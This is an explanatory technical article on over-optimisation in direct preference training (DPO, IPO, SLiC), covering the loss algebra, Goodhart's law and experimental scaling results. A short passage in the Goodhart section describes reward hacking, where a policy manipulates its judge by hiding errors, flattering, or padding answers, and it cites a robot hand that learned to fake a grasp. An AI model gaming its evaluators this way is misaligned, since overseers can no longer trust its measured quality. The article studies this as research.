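# Over-optimisation in direct preference training of language models, and the use of classifiers to rank a model's own outputs

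## What does preference training optimise, and what counts as over-optimisation?

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. The model can already write fluent text, and the aim is to make its answers more like the ones people want. The training data consists of comparisons in which a person or another model marks one of two answers to a prompt as better. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first uses these comparisons to train a separate model to score answers, then trains the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a scoring model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues.

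Comparisons capture what the trainers want only imperfectly, so a model can keep getting better at satisfying them while its answers get worse. Researchers call that stage over-optimisation. In RLHF, the obvious cause is that the language model learns to exploit the scoring model's mistakes. DPO doesn't use a scoring model, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that models trained with it deteriorate in much the same way. Understanding why requires some algebra to show what the DPO loss optimises.

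Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$. The policy is this distribution for the model being trained. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from the start of preference training. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose").

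### From comparisons to a reward

Most methods turn wins and losses into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward $r$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

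Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A reward gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. DPO relies on the fact that adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. The model cannot represent a cycle, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and it assigns each answer a single reward for everybody, although annotators differ. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists both as ways real preferences break the model's assumption.

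The classical pipeline has two steps. Trainers first fit a reward model to the pairs by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which pushes the score of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one. Then they train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

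The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. One can estimate it by sampling answers from the policy and averaging the log of how many times more likely each answer is under the policy than under the reference model. If the reference model splits evenly between two answers and the policy splits 90 to 10, the KL divergence is 0.37; if the two agree, it is zero. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kinds of answers that the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

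This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) give a short proof in an appendix to *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Dividing the objective by $\beta$ and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives $\log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

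The optimal policy is the reference model with each answer's probability reweighted by its reward, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the reweighting stronger. If the reference model finds two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy picks the better one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99.995% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

### The DPO loss

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, so the formula for $\pi^*$ is of little direct use. Rafailov and colleagues read it backwards instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

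$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a preference pair share a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference of their rewards, so the term cancels. What remains of the reward is $\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, the implicit reward: beta times the log of how much more likely the answer has become since training began. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and asking it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, yields the DPO loss for one pair:

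$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

Here $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards that $\pi_\theta$ gives the chosen and the rejected answer. This is the loss of a reward model, with the policy itself doing duty as that model.

As an example with invented but realistic numbers, suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the two answers are short summaries of a forum post. Each answer's log-probability is the sum of the natural logarithms of its words' probabilities.

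| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability before training (reference) | −42 | −40 |
| Log-probability after training (policy) | −40 | −48 |
| Change | +2 | −8 |
| Implicit reward (change × 0.1) | +0.2 | −0.8 |

Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$. After training, the gap between the implicit rewards is 1.0 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(1.0) = 0.313$. This modest improvement took a large change in behaviour. The chosen answer is now about seven times as likely as before, and the rejected one about 3,000 times less likely. At $\beta = 1$, a total shift of 1 in the log-probabilities, instead of 10, would have given the same loss. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model, and also requires it to move further to reach any given loss.

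The loss depends only on the gap. If the chosen answer had dropped from −42 to −45 and the rejected one from −40 to −53, the loss would again be 0.313, even though both answers had become less likely.

### IPO and SLiC as changes of one function

IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) and SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) are direct methods that differ from DPO mainly in the shape of the loss. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) write all three losses as $f(\beta\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the gap between the two log-ratios (10 in the example above) and $f$ is a convex function. DPO uses a logistic loss, IPO a squared loss, and SLiC a hinge loss, which is flat once the gap is large enough.

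| Method | $f(z)$, with $z = \beta\rho$ | Loss at $z=0$ | At $z=1$ | At $z=3$ | Pressure on the gap at $z=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.049 | weak, still widening it |
| IPO | $(z-1)^2$ | 1 | 0 | 4 | strong, narrowing it |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-z)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

In the worked example $z$ is exactly 1, so IPO and SLiC would stop widening the gap, while DPO would continue. The DPO gradient for the pair shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero.

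Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO because of that missing stopping point. Suppose 80% of people would prefer answer A to answer B, but the data set holds a single vote, for A. The recorded preference is then 100%, which the Bradley-Terry model can match only with an infinite reward gap, and the optimal DPO policy gives B a probability of zero whatever the value of $\beta$. Preference data sets often hold only one vote per pair. IPO sets a finite target for the gap, $\rho = 1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$ (the two notations agree when $\beta = 2\tau$). In their example with two answers, a reference model that gives both equal probability and a unanimous preference, the optimal IPO policy at $\tau = 1$ picks the preferred answer 62% of the time, and larger values of $\tau$ bring it closer to an even split.

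SLiC fits the family a little less neatly. The version that Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) tested in *SLiC-HF* applies a hinge loss to the policy's raw log-probabilities, with no reference model in the hinge. A second term limits how far the policy drifts by rewarding it for keeping a good target answer likely.

The loss in these methods measures change from the reference model, so it can be low even when the policy gives the chosen answer a lower probability than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) makes this point for IPO, whose target is a fixed margin on top of the reference model's gap between the two answers. If the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −55 and the rejected one −40, a shift of 10 towards the chosen answer brings the IPO loss to zero at $\beta = 0.1$ but leaves the chosen answer 5 behind.

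These losses also don't compute the KL divergence. Tang and colleagues expand $f$ around the starting point and find, for smooth losses such as DPO's and IPO's, a term that rewards widening the gap plus a penalty on its square. The gradient of this penalty has the same form as that of the KL divergence, but the penalty averages over the answers in the data set, while the KL divergence averages over answers that the policy now produces. Drift towards answers outside the data set therefore adds nothing to the penalty. In their summarisation runs, the two quantities moved together while the policy was near the reference model, but less closely when $\beta$ was small and the policy had moved far away. So $\beta$ controls the KL divergence only indirectly in these methods, and least reliably when the policy is far from the reference model, which is when control matters most.

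### Goodhart's law in preference training

The popular form of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower claim in a 1975 paper on British monetary management, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that produce such a collapse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies each of them to the case where the measure is a reward model.

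The regressional variant needs only noise. If a score equals true quality plus random error, the answers with the highest scores tend to have both high quality and errors in their favour. Suppose quality and error are independent, both normally distributed around zero with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 then has an expected quality of 1, because on average half of its score is error. A trainer who samples many answers and keeps the top scorer as "chosen" should therefore expect its quality to be lower than its score. But expected quality still rises with the score, only more slowly, so Gao and colleagues conclude that noise of this kind cannot by itself explain the falls in quality that they measured. Noise in which very large errors are more common could explain them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the error has a power-law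 tail thicker than that of true quality, quality and score become negatively correlated among the top scores. Whether a real ranker's errors are distributed this way has to be measured.

Extremal Goodhart is a failure of extrapolation. For example, longer answers may have been better across the range of lengths in the comparisons that trained a reward model, so the model scores longer answers higher at any length. Training then pushes the policy to write answers longer than any the annotators saw, where the extra words add nothing or do harm. Gao and colleagues expect this variant to account for most of the eventual decline in their experiments. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that it is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because no problem appears within the familiar range and the change can come suddenly.

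Length can also fail as a proxy within that range, for a causal reason. Suppose informative answers tend to be long and people like informative answers. Length and approval then share a cause, and a policy that pads its answers gets the length without the information. Manheim and Garrabrant tie this kind of failure to intervention, as opposed to selection, and preference training involves both. Picking the longer of two existing answers is selection, and on average it may well pick the more informative one. Training a policy to produce length is closer to intervention, which removes the reason length and approval were correlated.

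The adversarial variant requires an agent that has its own aims and acts on the measure. In preference training, this would be a policy that models its judge and exploits the judge's weaknesses, for example by concealing an error that an AI judge tends to miss. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for such strategies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), treats manipulation of the evaluator as an established category of behaviour, alongside cruder habits such as verbosity and flattery.

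### Over-optimisation, overfitting and bad targets

Over-optimisation is the stage at which further training raises the proxy score, or lowers the preference loss, while true quality falls. Identifying it requires measuring both the training objective and true quality. A policy whose quality is still rising, but by less than its score suggests, is not over-optimised by this definition.

When preference training uses a separate reward model, that model's score is the proxy being optimised. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) concede that "reward hacking" is not well defined for direct methods, because these methods don't train a separate reward model. They measure how far the policy has moved by its KL divergence from the reference model, and they estimate true quality by how often GPT-4 prefers the policy's summaries to human-written ones. As the KL divergence grows, this win rate first rises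 and then falls.

Overfitting is closely related to over-optimisation, and the literature uses the two words loosely. A model overfits when it learns chance features of a finite sample and so performs worse on fresh data of the same kind. Gao and colleagues count this as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on the sample. The single vote for answer A is an example, since more votes would have corrected the error. Fresh data does not generally correct over-optimisation. If annotators systematically favour confident wording, the held-out comparisons will reflect that bias too, and a policy that has learned to sound overconfident will still score well on them. The 2024 study also found that quality often declined before the policy had gone through the data set once, so repeated exposure to the same pairs cannot explain those declines.

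A target can also be wrong from the outset. Wang and colleagues call a proxy misspecified if it fails to rank answers as the true objective would. Some misspecification is unavoidable, and over-optimisation can't happen without it, but the proxy must at least be useful for the answers the model gives when training starts. Suppose a trainer wants warmth and uses a trait classifier (a small trained model that scores how strongly a text shows some trait) that in fact counts exclamation marks. If warm answers in the starting model's output do contain more exclamation marks, the first steps of training will help and later ones will hurt, so stopping early would prevent the harm. If warmth and exclamation marks are unrelated even in that output, there is no good stopping point. Training less therefore fixes over-optimisation, but with a bad target it only limits the damage.

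### Where the proxies sit

DPO relies on proxies in the labels, in the implicit reward, and often in a ranker, so it is misleading to call it a method without a proxy. Errors in each proxy have different consequences.

Preference labels are a proxy for what the trainers want. A person may choose an answer that looks right but isn't. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. An AI judge misses some flaws and favours some styles. A better loss function does not remove these labelling errors, because every direct method takes the labels as given.

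The implicit reward is a proxy for the preference labels. The labels cover only a tiny share of possible answers, so the policy has to generalise to the rest. In RLHF, a reward model does this generalising, and a separate training run then optimises the policy against its scores. In DPO, the policy does both at once, because an answer with a high implicit reward is by definition one that the policy has made more likely. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues used SLiC to train a model directly on human comparisons of other models' summaries. The comparison loss fell as expected, but the model's own summaries kept growing longer without levelling off. They suspected that the other models' summaries were too unlike their own model's output.

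Trainers use a ranker when they want new preference pairs from the model's own samples and cannot pay people to judge them. Zhao and colleagues sampled eight summaries per post and ranked them with a trained model. That model agreed with people on 73.23% of held-out comparisons; some of the remaining disagreement must come from human inconsistency, and the rest is ranker error. A trait classifier can also rank the samples. Its rankings then become the preference labels, and the policy fits its implicit reward to them as it would to human labels. Testing the policy on held-out pairs labelled by the same ranker measures only how well it has learned to match that ranker, so a policy can score almost perfectly while reproducing every systematic mistake the ranker makes.

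## Does quality fall as direct preference training goes further?

Measuring true quality throughout a training run takes thousands of judgements, which are expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell. Researchers studying DPO have since looked for the same rise and fall.

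### The curves for reward models

Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-$n$ sampling involves no training, and a larger $n$ just makes the selection stricter. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 at $n = 1{,}000$.

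Both curves take a simple form when plotted against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. With the gold score set to zero at the start,

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

The constants come from fitting the curves, and neither formula's $\beta$ is related to the $\beta$ in DPO. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Under the best-of-$n$ formula, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, quality peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL, so the decline is more gradual. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this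 second formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

They found both formulas by trying various shapes, which would normally be a reason for suspicion. But they chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the gold score up to $n = 60{,}000$, where the KL divergence is about 10.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and so degraded less under optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. The size of the policy mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning did not raise the gold score at any given KL. It only made the run settle sooner, much as stopping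 early would, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

They also found that reinforcement learning takes far more KL than best-of-$n$, both to improve quality and to reduce it. KL can therefore measure how far one method has gone, but it is not a sound basis for comparing policies produced by different methods, including DPO.

### The same experiment with DPO, IPO and SLiC

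Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models (a family of open research models) with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR data set, which has 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Combining the three model sizes with three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of $\beta$ gave 63 configurations, each trained for one epoch (one pass through the data). For each checkpoint, GPT-4 judged summaries of 256 posts that the models had not trained on, and the resulting win rates take the place of the gold score.

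Lowering $\beta$ raised the win rate up to a point and then reduced it. The win rate also rose and then fell within single runs. At low $\beta$, most of the 6.9B runs did best about a quarter of the way through the data, after some 23,000 pairs, and then got worse while the KL divergence kept rising. The timing of the peak is approximate because each run had only a handful of checkpoints.

IPO was the steadiest of the three losses. It kept the KL divergence lower at the same $\beta$, and at 6.9B it showed little or no decline in quality. DPO and SLiC behaved much like each other, which is a little surprising because SLiC's loss, like IPO's, stops widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses once it reaches a target. Only IPO's loss narrows the gap again if it overshoots. That may explain the difference, though the experiment didn't isolate this property.

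Larger models were also more stable. Under the same settings, the 1B model moved much further from its reference model and began to over-optimise almost at once. In DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model. This result therefore need not conflict with the finding by Gao and colleagues that policy size hardly changes where the peak lies. They used separate policy and reward models, and found that larger reward models were less prone to over-optimisation.

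Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the reinforcement-learning formula, $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, to the win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a curve in the square root of KL that rises and then falls, but they don't favour either formula or show that DPO declines for the same reason as reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues instead propose that DPO declines because the preference pairs leave the policy's behaviour on other answers largely undetermined.

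### Length

If the policy is exploiting something, length is the obvious suspect, since annotators often favour longer answers. To measure how much of the implicit reward comes down to length, Rafailov and colleagues sampled answers from each trained model on new prompts and fitted a straight line:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \varepsilon$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the answer, $\gamma$ is the slope, and $\varepsilon$ is the part that length does not explain. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the log-ratio that length accounts for. It was much higher for the 1B model than for the two larger ones, and at every size it was higher when the settings held the policy close to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy with little capacity, or little room to move away from the reference model, learns the simplest features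 that separate chosen from rejected answers, such as length.

The second of these results makes it harder to explain over-optimisation as runaway length, because length explained the most when the policy had moved the least, whereas quality fell when the policy had moved a lot. Rafailov and colleagues also trained the 2.8B model using DPO with a length penalty, and quality still rose and then fell. The penalised model had higher win rates once the comparison allowed for length, but it did worse than ordinary DPO at low KL, and the penalty may even have made the over-optimisation worse. So the policy must also be picking up features other than length, which the experiment does not identify.

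### What the training statistics miss

Two measures that don't need a judge, the accuracy of the implicit reward and the training loss, are poor guides to this decline. The accuracy is how often the implicit reward ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one in pairs held out from training. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between this accuracy and the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both classify pairs better and write better summaries. Among models of the same size, there was no visible relationship. The training loss was no more informative, unlike in ordinary pretraining, where a lower loss is a fairly dependable sign of a better model.

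The probability of the chosen answers often falls during DPO training, along with that of the rejected ones, and this also worries people. Some of the fall is expected, because trainers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers first, so those answers resemble samples from it. The average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over samples from the reference model equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the square root of this KL divergence, they got the same hump. A fall in the probability of chosen answers is therefore not a warning sign by itself, since a moderate fall accompanied improvement and a large one accompanied decline.

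These experiments have limits. The Pythia models are small and old by current standards, and Rafailov and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to train larger ones. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the hump is more credible as a pattern across dozens of runs than in any single curve. The judge was also a language model, with its own biases. Nearly all the results come from one summarisation data set, apart from a smaller check in which DPO and SLiC showed similar trends on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues.

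### Newer models and other judges

Several groups have since measured the same thing on newer models. The steepest fall is in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026), which used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the same Reddit summaries. With $\beta$ at 0.01, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. The win rate barely rose above 50% before it fell. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was already a capable assistant, and the summaries were several years older than the model, so it probably had little to learn from them. Four epochs is also a lot of training at such a small $\beta$.

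Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, used a more ordinary setup. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Zephyr and Mistral families, on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions with answers from many language models and scores from GPT-4. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to compare the trained models with the starting models on 805 prompts. All three models' win rates rose over the first few epochs and then dropped substantially. The peak came later than in the loose Pythia runs, which fits the tighter $\beta$, although the models, data and fine-tuning method differed too. They also tested the usual safeguard of stopping when the loss on held-out pairs is lowest, but it picked the wrong checkpoint because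 the checkpoints with the best win rates had a higher held-out loss.

The decline is probably not an artefact of using language models as judges, since it also appears when a reward model scores the outputs. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, scored summaries with a fixed gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues had done. At $\beta = 0.01$, over two epochs and three random seeds, DPO still over-optimised, as did most of the modified versions they compared it with. A reward model also has biases, but they are unlikely to match GPT-4's closely enough to produce the same curve by accident.

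All three of these papers propose a replacement for DPO, so the researchers had a reason to choose settings in which DPO does badly. He, Guo and colleagues (2026) also propose a replacement in *Ultra-DPO*, but their results show that over-optimisation, though easy to produce, can be negligible with a well-chosen $\beta$ and a normal length of training. They trained on Anthropic's dialogues and used GPT-5.2 as the judge. When they varied $\beta$, they saw the familiar pattern, in which the accuracy of the implicit reward on held-out pairs kept improving as KL grew, while the win rate against the reference model peaked and then declined. But in the DPO run that they tuned and reported in full, the win rate peaked at 84.7% and ended at 84.4%, a difference well within the noise for 1,000 test answers.

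The evidence on whether reinforcement learning does better is mixed. He and colleagues ran GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, and saw no decline over the range they tested. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which methods that sample from the current policy also over-optimised, but less than methods that train on a fixed set of pairs. A lower risk of decline does not necessarily mean a better model, though. At low KL, He and colleagues found that DPO had higher win rates than GRPO at a similar distance from the reference model, and their tuned DPO run finished above GRPO's 81.6%.

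They also took a measurement that helps explain why held-out accuracy is so uninformative. At five points during one epoch, they drew two answers from the current policy for each of 1,000 new prompts, ranked them by the implicit reward, and compared the ranking with GPT-5.2's. Agreement fell from 60.3% after a fifth of the epoch to 54.6% at the end, where 50% is chance. Held-out accuracy is measured on answers in the data set, which may no longer resemble what the policy writes. On the policy's own answers, the implicit reward was only a little better than chance early on and barely better by the end. Part of the drop may instead come from the policy's answers becoming more alike, which would make them harder for any judge to tell apart.

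### How much movement can a given amount of data support?

If quality peaks at some distance from the reference model, that distance should depend on the amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean law for its effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a law in which the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget.

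Their model is deliberately bare. There is a large stock of possible answers, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each answer suitable with probability $p$. Someone compares $M$ pairs of answers, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and a policy then picks an answer using the results. Its expected gain over a policy that knows nothing about the rewards satisfies

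$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The bound has two halves, and each has a short proof. The one for $K$ limits what a policy can gain by moving a given distance, however good its information. A standard inequality says that for any $t > 0$, the average of $t(R-\mu)$ under the new policy is at most $K$ plus the log of the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ under the old one, where $R$ is the reward of the answer it picks and $\mu$ the mean reward. For normally distributed rewards, that log is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

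$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

and the best choice of $t$ turns the right-hand side into $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Intuitively, answers that lie $z$ standard deviations above the mean have a frequency of roughly $e^{-z^2/2}$, so concentrating on them costs about $z^2/2$ in KL. A budget of $K$ therefore buys about $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. This is where the square root in the earlier curves comes from.

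The half for $M$ comes from the limit on what can be learned from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which at most about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. The data give no information about any other answer, so its expected quality is only average. The policy can therefore do no better than the best of roughly $2pM$ answers, and the highest of $N$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

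Aouad and colleagues also show that the bound is close to the best possible. If someone picks about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compares every pair among them, a policy can achieve a gain of the same form, with $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of $\log(1+2pM)$. When the budgets are large, this gain and the bound differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$. Random errors in the labels change the constants but not the form.

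The advice is to let $K$ grow as $\log(pM)$. A smaller KL budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, while a larger one adds no further gain and exposes the policy to the proxy's errors. Suppose $p = 0.01$. With 10,000 comparisons, the two halves of the bound meet at $K = 5.3$, which corresponds to best-of-$n$ with $n$ around 540. With 100,000 comparisons, they meet at $K = 7.6$, or $n$ around 5,400. Ten times the data justifies only 2.3 more units of KL and raises the ceiling on the gain by about a fifth. Beyond the point where the halves meet, the bound levels off but does not fall. Quality falls only if the proxy is wrong about the answers it scores highly, which the theorem does not describe.

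To test the law, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with current models. The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, they searched for the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ could reach with $n$ up to 8,192. They also tried policy tilting, which applies the formula for the optimal policy $\pi^*$ to the sampled answers, with the proxy score as the reward, without training the policy. In some runs they added noise that flipped 33.6% of the labels. The table shows how much of the variation in peak gold score ($R^2$) different functions of $M$ explain in four of their ten settings.

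| Proxy, labels and method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, clean, best-of-$n$ | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-$n$ | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-$n$ | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, clean, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Growth is clearly logarithmic or close to it, so each further gain requires multiplying the amount of data. The evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ and $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit equally well to within statistical error, and the square root fits significantly better only for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The data sets also grew by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, from 2 prompts in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest, so some of the benefit credited to more comparisons may come from more varied prompts.

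The experiment also departs from the theory because Aouad and colleagues tested the proxies on 128 new prompts with newly sampled answers. In the theoretical model, comparisons give no information about answers outside the data, whereas a real reward model generalises to new answers, and all of the measured gain depended on this generalisation. The parameter $p$ loosely represents this ability, and there is no obvious way to measure it for a real data set. The fits also cover only the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs, so the advice on choosing $K$ rests mainly on the theory.

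None of these tests involved DPO. Aouad and colleagues list policy training and human preferences as future work. Within their model the ceiling would still hold for DPO, because it applies to any method of learning a policy from $M$ comparisons. But best-of-$n$ and tilting choose among answers that the original policy already writes, while DPO changes the policy's weights and can produce answers that neither the original policy nor the data set would contain. It may also use KL less efficiently, as reinforcement learning does. A trainer with ten times the data can reasonably let a DPO policy move somewhat further, but would still need to sample from several checkpoints and judge the answers to find out how far.

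## Why does this happen when there is no separate reward model to exploit?

In RLHF, the policy generates new answers throughout training and eventually produces some that the reward model overrates. In DPO, the policy trains on a fixed set of preference pairs and generates nothing during training, yet its quality also rises and then falls. Researchers have proposed four explanations, which overlap and could all apply to the same training run.

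### The pairs leave most of the policy undetermined

A preference pair constrains only the gap between two log-ratios. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a prompt that has three possible answers. One annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, another prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, and nobody judges $y_3$. If the reference model gives each answer a probability of one third, the DPO loss for the two labels is

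$$-\log\sigma(\beta\rho) - \log\sigma(-\beta\rho), \qquad \rho = \log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}$$

This is lowest when $\rho = 0$, which happens whenever $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally likely. The third answer does not appear in the formula, so very different policies reach the same minimum.

| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | DPO loss | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.386 | 0 |
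| Drops the unseen answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.386 | 0.41 |
| Almost always gives the unseen answer | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 1.386 | 1.04 |

The DPO loss cannot distinguish these policies at any value of $\beta$, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF would, because it depends on the answers the policy currently gives.

The contradictory labels simplify the example by giving the logistic loss a finite minimum, but they are not essential. IPO has a finite target even for one consistent label. If that target is $\rho = 1$, the policies (0.73, 0.27, 0) and (0.0073, 0.0027, 0.99) both reach it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a single minimum if the data cover every answer the reference model can give. They note in an appendix that without this assumption there are infinitely many minima.

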